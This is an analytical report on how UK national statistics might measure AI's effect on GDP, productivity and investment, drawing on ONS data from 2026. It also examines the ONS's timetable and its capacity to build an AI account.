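The gain may not stay with the software firm, either. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that American industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, so AI may not be the cause. But if software firms pass on their savings, some of the benefit will appear as higher profits at the phone companies and banks that buy the software, or as lower bills for their customers.

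Economists can try to estimate these effects with a statistical model. The BEA study *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* does this because the US accounts have no line for AI. Its main model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs. The results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. This is a serious weakness because no official series gives the date.

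AI can make measured output fall. A law firm that charges £200 an hour might take ten hours to draft a contract without AI and two hours with it, cutting the client's bill from £2,000 to £400. If the price index is based on the hourly rate, the statistics show no change in price and an 80% fall in the volume of legal services. Basing the index on the price of a contract gives an 80% fall in price and no change in volume. The second method is better, but neither shows growth. GDP rises only when the client spends the £1,600 it saved on something else that UK firms make, or when the lawyers use the eight hours they saved to do more work.

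Coyle and Poquiz describe a gap between output and welfare that may close as the rest of the economy adjusts. They compare AI to the steam engine. If input-output tables had existed at the time, they would have shown more steam engines going into industry and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. Measuring that would have required a count of factories and mill workers. The modern equivalent of that count would be the task-based statistics they recommend. These could accompany an AI account, but hours saved cannot be added to pounds of GVA.

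### A UK laboratory with a foreign parent

The residency rule assigns a business unit's activity to the country where the unit is based, whoever owns it. The economic ownership rule, which determines where leased servers are recorded, also applies to AI models. Together, these rules can give very different figures for the same research.

Consider an invented AI laboratory in the UK that costs £500 million a year to run. Its foreign parent owns the models and earns £5 billion a year from them. To work out the effect on GDP, assume that:

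- The laboratory spends £400 million on staff and £100 million on computing that it rents from abroad.
- The parent pays the laboratory its costs plus 10%, or £550 million.
- The £5 billion consists of licence fees from companies outside the UK, which run the models at their own expense.
- If the UK unit owned the models, the ONS would value each year's new models at the same £550 million.
- The models last for more than a year.

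| | Foreign parent owns the models | UK unit owns the models |
|---|---|---|
| Research sold to the parent (exports) | £550m | £0 |
| New models (investment) | £0 | £550m |
| Licence fees (exports) | £0 | £5,000m |
| Rented computing (imports) | −£100m | −£100m |
| **Contribution to UK GDP** | **£450m** | **£5,450m** |
| Staff pay | £400m | £400m |
| Gross profit | £50m | £5,050m |

The researchers, their pay and their models are the same in both columns. When the parent owns the models, UK GDP includes the laboratory's work but none of the £5 billion. When the UK unit owns the models, GDP is £5 billion higher, nearly all of it profit. Most of that profit would still belong to the foreign parent, so gross national income, which deducts income that foreign owners earn in the UK, would rise by much less than GDP.

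A transfer of ownership could make the UK's AI industry appear to grow twelvefold in a year, even if nobody hired a researcher. An AI account would have to treat the transfer as GDP does, because a thematic account keeps the core national accounts rules. The ONS could publish a laboratory's pay and running costs separately from its income from models, so that readers could see which had changed.

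Deciding who owns a model is difficult. The UK unit might hold the patents while the parent funds the research, sets the prices and bears any losses, in which case the parent is probably the economic owner. Ownership can also be shared. A parent might license its UK unit to copy a model, distribute the copies and support the customers. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* applies the existing software rule to AI. Under that rule, such a licence counts as a sale of part or all of the original. The UK would record an investment and an equal import, then the income from the copies in later years.

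The contribution to GDP also depends on the price the group sets internally for the laboratory's work. If the parent paid the laboratory its costs plus 20%, UK GDP would be £50 million higher for the same work.

Coyle and Poquiz recommend more detailed trade statistics, and input-output tables that link industries in different countries. These would show payments between the laboratory and its parent more clearly. But both would still rely on the companies' own answers about who owns what and on the prices the companies set. The UK may also have so few laboratories of this size that a published total would reveal one company's figures.

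Measuring AI by the computing it uses would give yet another answer. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate American AI production from the electricity US data centres use. In the UK, their method would miss almost all of the laboratory's activity, because its computers are abroad.

### AI that nobody pays for

In May 2025, ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, according to figures that Coyle and Poquiz cite. Fewer than 4% of users were therefore paying for that service.

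The accounts include the cost of serving people who use the free version, as part of the provider's spending on staff, electricity and computing, but household consumption does not include the service itself. Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to value it: count what it costs to supply, ask people in experiments how much money they would want for giving it up, or use the price of the paid version.

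The choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose 10 million people in the UK use a free chatbot. Each user costs the provider £10 a year and would want £80 a year to give the chatbot up, while the paid version costs £240 a year.

| Method | Value of free use |
|---|---|
| Cost of supply | £100m |
| Experiments | £800m |
| Price of the paid version | £2,400m |

The last figure is almost certainly too high, because these people could have paid £240 and chose not to. The first uses real spending, but it would fall whenever the provider found a cheaper way to run the chatbot, even if users liked it just as much. Experiments come closest to measuring the benefit, although people may not know what they would actually accept.

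Korinek and McKelvey avoid part of the problem by measuring computing instead of revenue, so their estimates automatically include free use. They see this as a practical reason to base an AI account on production. But this approach measures what providers supply, not what users gain.

If a café owner uses a free chatbot to write a menu instead of paying a designer, GDP already includes both the café's saving and the designer's lost sale. But the tables contain no payment to an AI company that would connect either to AI.

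### Falling prices

To tell whether the UK is using more AI or just paying more for it, the ONS needs a deflator, the price index that turns a change in spending into a change in volume. The calculation is a division:

change in volume = change in spending ÷ change in price

If spending on AI rises by 20% and the price of AI of a given quality halves, volume is 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 times what it was. The same rise in spending gives very different estimates of volume with other price indices.

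| Change in the price of AI of a given quality | Volume compared with the year before |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 times |
| Down 20% | 1.5 times |
| Down 50% | 2.4 times |
| Down 94% | 20 times |

The last row is realistic. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of running AI models in the US, measured per answer, falls by about 94% a year. They took weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and followed the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price of a given amount of text fell by about 97% a year, but answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell by less.

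They used this index, and a slower one for the cost of training models, to estimate an "AI GDP" for the US. They treated all AI computing as if it took place on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. Before adjusting for price changes, the island's GDP grew by about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching $251 billion. After the adjustment, it grew by about 2,600% a year.

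That second number is hard to interpret because the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, as Korinek and McKelvey accept. A model that scores twice as well on a test may be no more use to someone who wants an email proofread. For lack of data, they also had to assume that computing was split equally between training models and running them. The direction is surely right, since the price of a given level of performance has collapsed. But if an ONS account published growth of 2,600%, the figure would mostly reflect how models perform on tests.

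Ordinary price indices can miss improvements in AI services. Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians usually adjust for quality in goods with stable, visible features, such as cars, whereas an AI service can improve every few weeks at the same monthly price. The Inter-secretariat Working Group gives the example of Stitch Fix, an American company whose AI helps stylists choose clothes for customers and improves as it learns from what they return. If Stitch Fix rented the AI, the guidance would treat that improvement as a fall in the subscription price. This would require measuring the improvement, and Coyle and Poquiz suggest using performance tests and customer ratings.

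More accurate AI prices would change GDP less than the table implies, because businesses buy much of the AI as an input. If a UK company sells £1 billion of AI to UK businesses one year and £1.2 billion the next, and the price halves, its output rises to £2.4 billion in the first year's prices. Its customers' inputs rise by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out in GDP. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been at most 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, and only if all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final goods and services. They do not claim that errors in measuring AI are yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

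A more accurate price index could reduce measured growth in a country that imports its AI. If the £1.2 billion went to a foreign supplier, the ONS would subtract £2.4 billion of imports in the first year's prices instead of £1.2 billion. Real GDP would be lower unless the statistics also captured what UK businesses did with the extra AI. Correcting the price of AI without correcting the prices of the legal advice, insurance and software that people make with it could leave the UK figures less accurate.

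### How long a model lasts

GDP does not deduct depreciation, so how long a model lasts matters mainly for the capital stock, which economists use to estimate productivity. If the UK laboratory owned its models and spent £550 million a year on new ones, the models in use would have cost a total of £1.1 billion if each lasted two years, or £2.75 billion if each lasted five.

The Inter-secretariat Working Group suggests that businesses might separate AI from other software in their accounts by its longer expected life, since a system that learns may gain value with age. It concedes, though, that the tasks a system has learned may become obsolete. The advice predates the launch of ChatGPT and looks doubtful for large language models, which developers replace often.

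A very short model life would affect GDP, because an asset has to be useful in production for more than a year. On a strict reading, a laboratory that retired each model after ten months would record no investment, and the £550 million in the right-hand column of the laboratory table would disappear. The ONS could avoid this by treating all models as assets with a short average life, as the new SNA allows for data, but it would still need to know how long businesses keep using them. Without that information, it could use the lifetime of ordinary software, much as it uses the lifetime of computer hardware for servers.

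### Which problems need a different account

A thematic account can deal with more of these problems than an extended account can, but nearly all of them need data the ONS does not have.

| Problem | Type of account | New data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI bundled into other products | Thematic | Spending on AI features, from sellers as well as buyers |
| AI built in-house, at cost | Thematic | Staff time spent building AI |
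| Benefits of in-house AI beyond its cost or market price | Extended | Evidence of what the systems achieve |
| Models owned abroad | Thematic | Ownership of models, and payments within multinational groups |
| Free AI used by households | Extended | Use of free services, and experiments on their value |
| Falling prices | Thematic | Prices of AI at a fixed quality |
| Lifetimes of models | Thematic | How long businesses use each model |
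| Gains to businesses that use AI | Neither can isolate them | Output and AI use of the same businesses over several years |

The last row would remain empty even if the ONS filled all the others. The gains are already in GDP, so an extended account would add nothing, and a thematic account can only rearrange transactions that took place. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare businesses that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Even that comparison could be misleading, because well-run businesses may adopt AI sooner and would probably have grown faster without it.

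## August to November 2026: how much UK growth can be credited to AI

On 13 August 2026, less than six weeks before publishing its plan for an AI account, the ONS released GDP figures that showed why such an account would be useful. Its *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 0.4%. Output in information and communication, the sector that includes software, telecoms and broadcasting, rose by 2.7%, mainly because computer programming and consultancy grew by 3.7%. Reuters, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, calculated that the sector had contributed almost half of the quarter's growth and called the figures the clearest sign yet that Britain was benefiting from the AI boom.

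The third quarter was stronger, with GDP up 0.7% and programming and consultancy up 4.4%, according to the November edition of the ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026). Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reported that programming and consultancy had grown at its fastest rate in three years. It quoted the ONS's chief economist, Grant Fitzner, as saying there was continued evidence that AI-linked businesses had helped. GDP had grown by at least 0.5% for three quarters running, for the first time since the recovery from the pandemic.

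| Change on the previous quarter | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.5% (first estimate 0.4%) | 0.7% |
| Information and communication | 2.7% (first estimate) | 2.1% |
| Computer programming and consultancy | 3.7% (first estimate) | 4.4% |
| All investment (GFCF) | 1.2% (first estimate) | 1.7% |
| Business investment | 1.7% (first estimate) | 0.4% |
| Output per hour | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The ONS revised second-quarter GDP in *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) after receiving late replies from some businesses and new VAT data.

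People who think AI is already lifting growth cite three series in this table: the programming industry, spending on equipment and output per hour. More cautious economists conclude from the same series that nobody can tell yet whether it is.

### Growth in computer programming

In its November bulletin, the ONS calls programming and consultancy the largest driver of GDP growth across 2026. It says that many of the businesses reporting the biggest increases in turnover work in AI and cloud computing, but that the way it collects the data would make their exact effect difficult to quantify.

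The information and communication sector's contribution is easier to estimate than AI's. If the sector's growth of 2.7% produced almost half of GDP growth of 0.4%, it must make up about 7% of the economy. In the third quarter it grew by 2.1%, which would have added about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of GDP growth. Its share of GDP growth fell by more than half, even though programming sped up, because other industries were growing too. Rental and leasing rose by 6.6%. August's "almost half" also looks too high now. If later revisions have not changed the sector's own growth much, it contributed less than two-fifths of the revised GDP growth of 0.5%.

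Programming output grew by 3.8% in the first quarter, according to the Reuters report. If we also assume that the rest of the sector neither grew nor shrank in the third quarter, programming output rose by roughly 12.4% over the three quarters.

Programming's share of the economy ≈ 7% × (2.1 ÷ 4.4) ≈ 3.3%

Contribution over three quarters ≈ 3.3% × 12.4% ≈ 0.4 percentage points

GDP grew by 1.8% over the same period, so programming accounted for a little under a quarter of the growth, which is a lot for one industry.

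AI may account for less than the full 0.4 points, because some of it came from firms that maintain ordinary websites. However, AI could also have grown by more than the whole industry did. Suppose AI sales rose by £3 billion while sales of other software fell by £1 billion because customers switched. The industry would have grown by £2 billion. One economist could credit AI with £3 billion of growth, and another with £2 billion at most. A third might say that AI added very little, because customers would otherwise have spent most of the money on ordinary software.

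The industry's growth is also somewhat uncertain, because the ONS does not yet have final figures for the goods and services that businesses used up in 2025 and 2026. It assumes that each industry's inputs are the same share of output as in 2024, and estimates the change in GVA from turnover and output. This works well if businesses keep working the same way, but an AI company that rents a lot of computing, or builds its product on a foreign company's model, may have much higher costs for each pound of sales than the software firms that made up the industry in 2024.

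The invented software industry from the earlier example has output of £100 billion, inputs of £40 billion and GVA of £60 billion. Its sales now rise by 4.4%, and prices do not change.

| Inputs used for each extra £1 of sales | Increase in GVA | Growth in GVA |
|---|---|---|
| 40p, as before | £2.64bn | 4.4% |
| 70p | £1.32bn | 2.2% |
| 95p, for a firm that mostly resells foreign AI | £0.22bn | 0.4% |

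An early estimate would show growth of 4.4% in all three cases. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale, and the error could be in the opposite direction if software firms were using AI instead of paying outside contractors. But AI is the kind of change that makes an old ratio unreliable.

Import figures would not correct the error quickly. For the latest two quarters, the ONS gives the output figures priority over the income and spending figures. About half of the data on trade in services comes from a survey, and until early 2027 the ONS will have to forecast the survey's results for its first estimates. If British software firms suddenly paid far more to AI companies in California, the first estimate could easily miss it.

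Estimates of GDP growth are also uncertain. The ONS calculates that since 2000 its first estimate of quarterly growth has differed from the figure published three years later by an average of 0.27 percentage points, up or down. It has already revised growth in the second quarter of 2025 from 0.3% to zero. The entire information and communication sector contributed about 0.15 points to growth in the third quarter of 2026, less than the average revision.

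The planned account is better suited to this dispute than to the other two. It could split the industry's output into AI and other software, and show whether one grew at the expense of the other. It could also replace the 2024 ratio with data on the inputs AI firms actually use, and show how much of those inputs they import, provided the ONS asks them. It could not show what customers would have bought without AI.

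### Spending on computers and other equipment

The argument from investment is that businesses are building the computing capacity AI needs. Spending on plant and machinery reached £22.1 billion in the second quarter, just below the record set in early 2022, which owed a lot to the timing of tax breaks. The ONS attributed the high spending to computer hardware and weapons systems. Andrew Wishart, an economist at the bank Berenberg, told Reuters that the increase in technology investment suggested that building computing power for AI had boosted business investment.

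British manufacturers seemed to be benefiting too. Output of computers, electronics and optical products was 10.7% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, the fastest growth among the 13 branches of manufacturing. It rose by another 4.6% in the third quarter. Some of this output may have gone into data centres, but the figures do not show who bought it.

The evidence that AI drove growth is weaker for the third quarter. Total investment rose by 1.7%, but the ONS named transport equipment and "other machinery" as the main drivers, not computers. Business investment rose by only 0.4%, so at least three-quarters of the increase in total investment must have come from elsewhere, for example from government or housing.

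Part of the 1.7% rise in investment in the third quarter may come from a statistical adjustment. The ONS added £1 billion to investment that quarter to help the different measures of GDP agree. GDP is about £3,000 billion a year and investment is just under a fifth of it, so a 1.7% quarterly rise is about £2.4 billion. If the ONS made no similar adjustment to the second quarter, the £1 billion accounts for about two-fifths of the rise. The data are probably not yet firm enough to credit AI with the investment growth of late 2026.

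Looking at a longer period, Allas finds a recovery in business investment, which grew by 3.7% a year after inflation in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.5% a year in the two years before. Information and communication was one of the biggest contributors, which she calls suggestive. Yet investment across the whole economy averaged 18.8% of GDP over the latest two years, hardly more than the 18.6% of 2014 to 2019. The UK has returned to its usual rate of investment, which was already low by international standards, so this could be an ordinary recovery in which AI played some part.

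Her more detailed figures, which sort investment by how likely it is to relate to AI, could support either side.

| Likely link to AI | Growth a year, 2019–2022 | Growth a year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Possibly | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Unlikely | not given | 0.6% |

Allas concludes that it would be premature to say AI is driving the recovery in a major way, though she describes this as a judgement call. She accepts that AI-related investment seems to be growing fast. Investment took off in the categories where AI spending would be at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and barely grew elsewhere, which could be evidence of an AI boom. But the "probably" group is small, and nobody knows how much of the larger "possibly" group is AI.

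 Her annual data also stop at the end of 2025, before the hardware spending that Reuters reported.

Imports also limit how much equipment spending adds to GDP, as with the insurer's servers. Goods imports rose by 1.6% in the third quarter, and machinery and transport equipment were among the main contributors.

The AI account could settle part of this argument. Weapons and computers are different types of asset, so separating them is fairly easy. Separating servers that run AI from servers that run payrolls would require information from the companies that own them. Subtracting the right imports would require knowing which servers came from abroad. Much of the software in Allas's "possibly" group would still need an estimated AI share. The account also could not show whether a company that bought AI servers would otherwise have spent the money on something else, such as a warehouse.

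### A new measure of output per hour

The third argument concerns productivity, usually measured as GVA divided by the hours worked to produce it. The ONS can estimate GVA reasonably well, but in 2026 it twice changed its view on how best to count the hours.

For many years the ONS relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks households about their work. *How the ONS measures productivity* (Heys, 2026) explains that falling response rates made the survey's estimate of hours less certain. The ONS has since improved the survey, which now finds more people in work. This makes employment seem to grow faster than it really does, and productivity more slowly. Over the six quarters to early 2026, the survey recorded 377,000 more employees while tax records showed 133,000 fewer, according to figures cited in *The boom in the denominator* (Du, 2026).

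In June the ONS therefore recommended a measure that counts employees from payroll tax records. Those records do not include hours, so the ONS still had to multiply the number of workers by average hours from the same household survey.

On 17 November the ONS (2026) replaced it with the "component approach", which starts with people's usual hours, adds overtime, and subtracts leave, sickness and other absences. Someone who usually works 37 hours a week, and averages one hour of overtime and five hours of holiday and illness, would count as working 33 hours. The ONS checks usual hours against its annual survey of earnings, which it also uses to estimate in-house software.

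The change greatly altered the results for the second quarter. In *Q2 2026*, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) had found that quarter hard to interpret because the two older measures had moved further apart. Both showed output per hour falling, but by different amounts.

| Output per hour, Q2 2026 | Change on the quarter | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey (August) | −1.2% | −0.2% |
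| Payroll records (August) | −0.8% | 0.7% |
| Component approach (November) | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Revisions to GVA explain a small part of the difference, and the rest comes from how the ONS estimates hours worked. On the new measure, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% above its 2019 average. On the household survey measure, it was 3.4% above its 2019 average. Both measures divide the same GVA by an estimate of hours.

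This change of method made the UK's recent productivity record look much better, but it also improved the record from before generative AI, so the revision is not evidence that AI raised growth. The ONS revised the whole series back to 1997, and now finds that output per hour grew faster in the UK between 1997 and 2025 than in any other G7 country except the US.

### Why output per hour rose

Aubrey (2026) argues in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?* that AI's effects are starting to show through data centres. The information and communication sector made the largest contribution to growth in output per hour between 2019 and 2025. Its fastest-growing parts were telecoms and information services, which include data centres. Aubrey draws on a suggestion by John Van Reenen, an economist at the London School of Economics, that these might be the "first macro-economic flowers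 of the AI boom".

The timing weakens this argument. Much of the period came before businesses adopted AI in large numbers, and the data centres that Aubrey names opened only in 2025. He also acknowledges that telecoms growth partly reflects a new price index, which has fallen by 21% since 2019. The growth in 2026 came mainly from programming, which was not among the fastest-growing parts of the sector in his figures, so the two may not reflect the same boom.

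More recent evidence is mixed. The Economics Observatory's *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that economists at Morgan Stanley attribute the 2.5% rise in output per hour mainly to high-value services, especially technology. It also cites a Bank of England estimate that AI raised productivity at surveyed firms by about 0.5% over three years, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. If that applied to the whole economy, AI would explain between 4% and 8% of the 2.5% rise. The effect may be growing, but changing the measure of hours worked moved the annual figure for the second quarter by far more than AI's estimated contribution.

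Allas, too, sees little evidence so far that AI is contributing to productivity growth across the economy. Another reason for caution is that, in the new series, output per hour grew by 4.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 but by only 2.5% in the following year, when more businesses were using AI. The ONS advises people to look at longer trends instead of single quarters, which applies to arguments both for and against an AI effect.

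Du questions whether British firms have improved. Writing before the new measure came out, she cited the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, which attributes 77% of the improvement in productivity growth to slower growth in hours. GDP had grown by 1.3% a year over the two years to mid-2026, down from 2.0% a year between 2016 and 2019. The latest figures weaken her argument a little, since GVA rose by 2.0% in the year to the third quarter while hours fell by 0.5%. But output is still growing no faster than in the late 2010s, so any improvement in productivity growth since then would have to come from slower growth in hours.

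AI could itself have reduced hours, if businesses are using it to do the same work with fewer people. Aubrey thinks this may be starting in law and accountancy, though he finds it hard to distinguish from the business cycle. The increases in employers' national insurance and the minimum wage in April 2025 are at least as plausible an explanation. AI is unlikely to have caused the job losses in hotels and restaurants, where Du notes that payroll employment fell by 2.8% in the year to July 2026, compared with 0.3% across the economy.

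Weak firms may also be closing, which can raise average productivity without any firm becoming more productive or adopting AI. Suppose two restaurants' staff each work 1,000 hours a month, and one produces £20 of value added per hour and the other £40, so the average is £30. If the first closes and its staff find no other work, the average rises to £40 but total output falls by a third. If the second restaurant hires them all and they become as productive as its existing staff, the average also rises to £40, but total output rises by a third. In 2024, 14% of UK businesses closed and 12.6% were new, so Du has some reason to think this effect matters.

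The Resolution Foundation reached a more optimistic conclusion because low-productivity sectors had not shrunk as a share of jobs, which suggested that productivity was rising within sectors. Du replies that this does not rule out her explanation. Both restaurants are in hospitality, so the closure of one looks like a productivity gain within the sector.

An AI account could not settle this dispute. If the ONS added figures on jobs and hours, the account could at most show output per hour among the people who produce AI. It would record what businesses paid to use AI, and a restaurant that closed would disappear from the totals. Du recommends using the ONS's business records to separate improvements within firms from the movement of workers between them. Researchers would also need to know which of those firms used AI and when they started.

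The ONS plans to publish productivity figures for each industry on the new basis in March 2027. They should show whether the gains are mostly in technology or have spread to the industries that buy it. If output per hour has risen in banking and law but not in hospitality, the case for AI will look stronger, though the rise could also be due to the weakest banks and law firms closing.

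## The timetable from 2027 to 2031 and the ONS's capacity to keep it

In July, Benford promised an "AI development plan", also by March 2027, setting out how the ONS will strengthen its data collection and measurement of AI. He gave no date for a first estimate from the AI account. The other improvements the account needs depend on larger projects, most of which the ONS is carrying out for other reasons.

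| When | Step | What it would add to the AI account | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2026 | Final list of new product codes (CPA 2026) | A newer set of products for the tables | Sales and purchases reported under the new codes |
| By the end of 2026 | Experimental estimates of the value of data | A starting point for valuing training data | The share of the data that businesses use for AI |
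| By March 2027 | AI development plan | Decisions on what to collect | The data |
| By about mid-2027 | Digital Economy Survey pilot | Tested questions | National totals |
| During 2027 | New labour force survey becomes the main source | Better figures on workers and hours | Which workers build or use AI |
| About 2028 | First balanced accounts for 2026 | Firmer figures on what software firms sell and use up | AI's share of them |
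| About 2031 | New industry codes (SIC 2026) reach the accounts | More up-to-date industries | AI made by firms whose main business is something else |

The dates of 2028 and 2031 are estimates based on how the ONS compiles its accounts. The others are the ONS's own targets.

### From a pilot survey to new industry codes

The Digital Economy Survey could fill the largest gap in the data by measuring what businesses pay for AI. But a pilot mainly tests whether the questions work, and its sample is usually too small for national totals. The ONS would then have to run the full survey twice before it could measure growth. The ONS also wants the survey to help it implement the new edition of the Balance of Payments Manual, the international rules for recording transactions with other countries, so questions about AI will probably compete for space with questions about trade.

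Most of the countries consulted on the 2025 SNA wanted product codes for AI. Even if CPA 2026 includes one, its row will stay empty until businesses report sales and purchases under that code.

The new industry codes will take longer. The ONS published SIC 2026 in the spring and expects to finish matching the old codes to the new ones by the end of the year. It then has to adapt its computer systems, which it expects to take several years, and start using the new codes to draw survey samples. Sampling depends on the register of businesses, which the ONS is replacing at the same time.

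In July the ONS did not say when the accounts would use the new codes. It planned to balance the 2024 accounts for the first time in Blue Book 2026. With the same two-year gap, if businesses first reported on the new basis for 2029, their figures would reach the balanced accounts in Blue Book 2031. An earlier date looks unlikely because so much work remains.

Changing the codes also makes growth harder to measure. Suppose the ONS splits an old software code in two, and in 2029 one of the new codes accounts for 30% of the sales. Matching the old code to the new ones would not show how sales divided between them in 2026. If the ONS applied the 30% share to every earlier year, both new categories would appear to have grown at the same rate. To avoid this, it would need to classify the same businesses under both systems for several years.

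The two-year gap also affects the argument over growth in 2026. On the present timetable, the ONS will first balance that year's accounts in Blue Book 2028, when it can replace the 2024 ratio of inputs to output with newer data. The wait may shorten slightly, because the ONS has been trying to speed up its Annual Business Survey so it can start producing the 2027 edition earlier.

### How much of the 2025 SNA the UK will adopt

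The ONS is adopting the 2025 SNA in parts. In its July update, it described this work as essential in the near term, particularly where the changes affect headline figures such as GDP and net domestic product (GDP minus the depreciation of assets). It had deferred some lower-priority recommendations and did not say what share of the changes it would make or when it would finish.

On that ordering, counting data as an asset should come early, because it raises GDP. The optional line for AI within software would probably come much later, since it leaves GDP unchanged. Even high-priority changes can be slow. For example, the new standard also requires the ONS to deduct the depletion of natural resources when it calculates net domestic product, and the ONS expects that work alone to take several years. The UK could therefore miss the IMF's 2029–2030 target for some of the standard. The ONS can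 publish a thematic account on AI before it finishes adopting the standard, because a thematic account only has to follow the core rules that a country already uses.

### What went wrong at the ONS

These projects compete for staff with the repair of older statistics. In October 2023 the ONS stopped using the Labour Force Survey for its labour market figures. The survey had only 145 face-to-face interviewers then, and 376 by June 2026. In 2025 the ONS cancelled its monthly producer price release seven times because of problems with its methods, and postponed one release each on trade and retail sales. It also made significant errors in its statistics on trade, inflation and the public finances.

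Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, reviewed the ONS's performance in 2025. His review and other recent ones by the statistics watchdog and the National Audit Office pointed to weak prioritisation, outdated processes, and failings in management and culture, according to *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank. The institute adds that the ONS's funding has been roughly flat in real terms since 2020, while demand for its statistics has risen sharply.

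In September 2026, MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee described a toxic culture at senior levels of the ONS around the time that some of its data became unreliable, according to UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026). They also criticised the Cabinet Office and the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, for not taking appropriate action. The chair of the board and the National Statistician stepped down during the inquiry. The MPs welcomed the reforms that followed, and the committee's chair, Simon Hoare, saw early signs that the organisations were bringing the problem under control.

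UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026) reports that the Authority accepted the findings in November. The Authority conceded that progress on its household surveys had slowed because data-sharing between government departments had not improved. It and the government also promised to revisit the ONS's leadership structure over the coming months, so the people who approve the AI development plan may not be those who carry it out.

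### Articles on time, systems late

The ONS published its article on business use of AI on 20 July and its approach to the AI account in September, both as planned. It also met its November target for changing its headline measure of productivity, although it had not yet processed the data for individual industries (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*).

The ONS has been less punctual with large systems. By April 2026 it had delivered 65 of the 93 milestones planned for the previous financial year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford, Director General for Surveys and Economic Statistics Group* (2026). It had also postponed the switch to its new labour force survey from November 2026 to 2027, because of limited resources and difficulty connecting its systems. Based on this record, the ONS will probably publish the AI development plan on time.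 The new industry codes are much more likely to be late, because they need changes to the register, the surveys and the accounts.

The ONS corrected 17 errors in its economic statistics between March and May 2026, down from 31 in the previous three months, and none since January had been "higher impact". One quarter's fall is weak evidence of better quality, because the number fluctuates through the year and depends on how many errors the ONS finds. But the statistics watchdog seems reassured. In July it said it would comment publicly on the ONS's progress updates only when it saw a need to intervene.

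In June 2026 the ONS had the equivalent of 3,298 full-time staff working on surveys and economic statistics, 423 more than a year earlier but still well below its target of 3,735. To reach the target, it would have to add another 437, slightly more than it added over that year. Some of the earlier increase came from closing another programme, the Integrated Data Service, which it cannot do again.

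The ONS is also running the old and new labour force surveys side by side. In May 2026 a systems error sent too many interviewers to the new survey and reduced responses to the old one for more than five weeks. The ONS says running both will limit its ability to improve other economic statistics until it can stop.

Several of the delays affect the data that an AI account needs:

- Slow recruitment has pushed some milestones beyond March 2027 in the teams for the balance of payments and trade in services, which includes foreign AI subscriptions.
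- The ONS has dropped questions on globalisation from the first version of its new annual business survey. Depending on their wording, they might have helped to show which UK laboratories own their models.
- The AI account needs better price data, but the ONS's wider overhaul of business prices is on hold. It still plans to improve the deflators used in the accounts.
- It is expanding the units that deal with its largest respondents more slowly than planned. These companies probably account for much of the country's AI spending.

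### Repairing old figures or measuring AI

In November 2025 the ONS announced that it would produce a narrower range of statistics, a policy it calls "putting quality before quantity". It keeps a "waiting room" of projects it considers valuable but cannot yet staff. The ONS had begun to move in this direction before the announcement. Research Live's *Operational and governance reforms needed at ONS, says review* reported that it was moving analysts from social policy to its core statistics and paying for more door-to-door interviewers.

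The Tony Blair Institute supports the repairs but thinks a programme aimed mainly at past failures could leave the statistical system unprepared for AI. It wants a permanent "AI Transformation Tracker" covering the adoption and effects of AI among businesses, workers and public services, so that ministers can see changes while there is still time to act. It also proposes a frequently updated list of industries and more use of data held by companies. Even after supermarket scanner data entered the UK's consumer price index in March 2026, only about 17% of the basket used sources other than in-person collection, compared with more than 40% in Canada and the Netherlands.

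The institute is right that an account with a two-year delay is a poor early warning system. A tracker could report within weeks, as the ONS's business survey does for adoption. But it would not show how much AI adds to GDP unless it also collected data on spending and matched it with sales. Frequently updating the list of industries could also repeat the relabelling problem in the government's AI sector study.

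In his July post, Benford put the priorities in the opposite order to the institute, which he did not mention. He wrote that the most pressing task was to restore quality, and that the ONS's methods would need to evolve "in the medium term" to remain relevant. He accepted that the ONS should start updating its methods during the year, and offered the AI account and the development plan as first steps. In *Listening, learning and looking to the future*, the new National Statistician, Loranger (2026), described the same tension between providing timelier, more detailed data and maintaining quality, but did not choose between them. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) wrote to him the same day to support concentrating on economic statistics first.

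A small poll in September 2026 suggests that economists mostly agree with Benford's order. The CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* asked a panel which improvement would do most for economic policy. Of the 18 who answered, about 11 chose labour market statistics and about two chose the digital economy. Panellists could choose only one area, so the others may still have thought measuring AI was important.

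One panellist, Jonathon Hazell of the London School of Economics, called the Labour Force Survey the ONS's worst important product and doubted its figures on hours worked. He also wanted timely data on output and productivity by industry, to show which industries benefit from AI, but thought the existing figures were revised too heavily to support firm conclusions.

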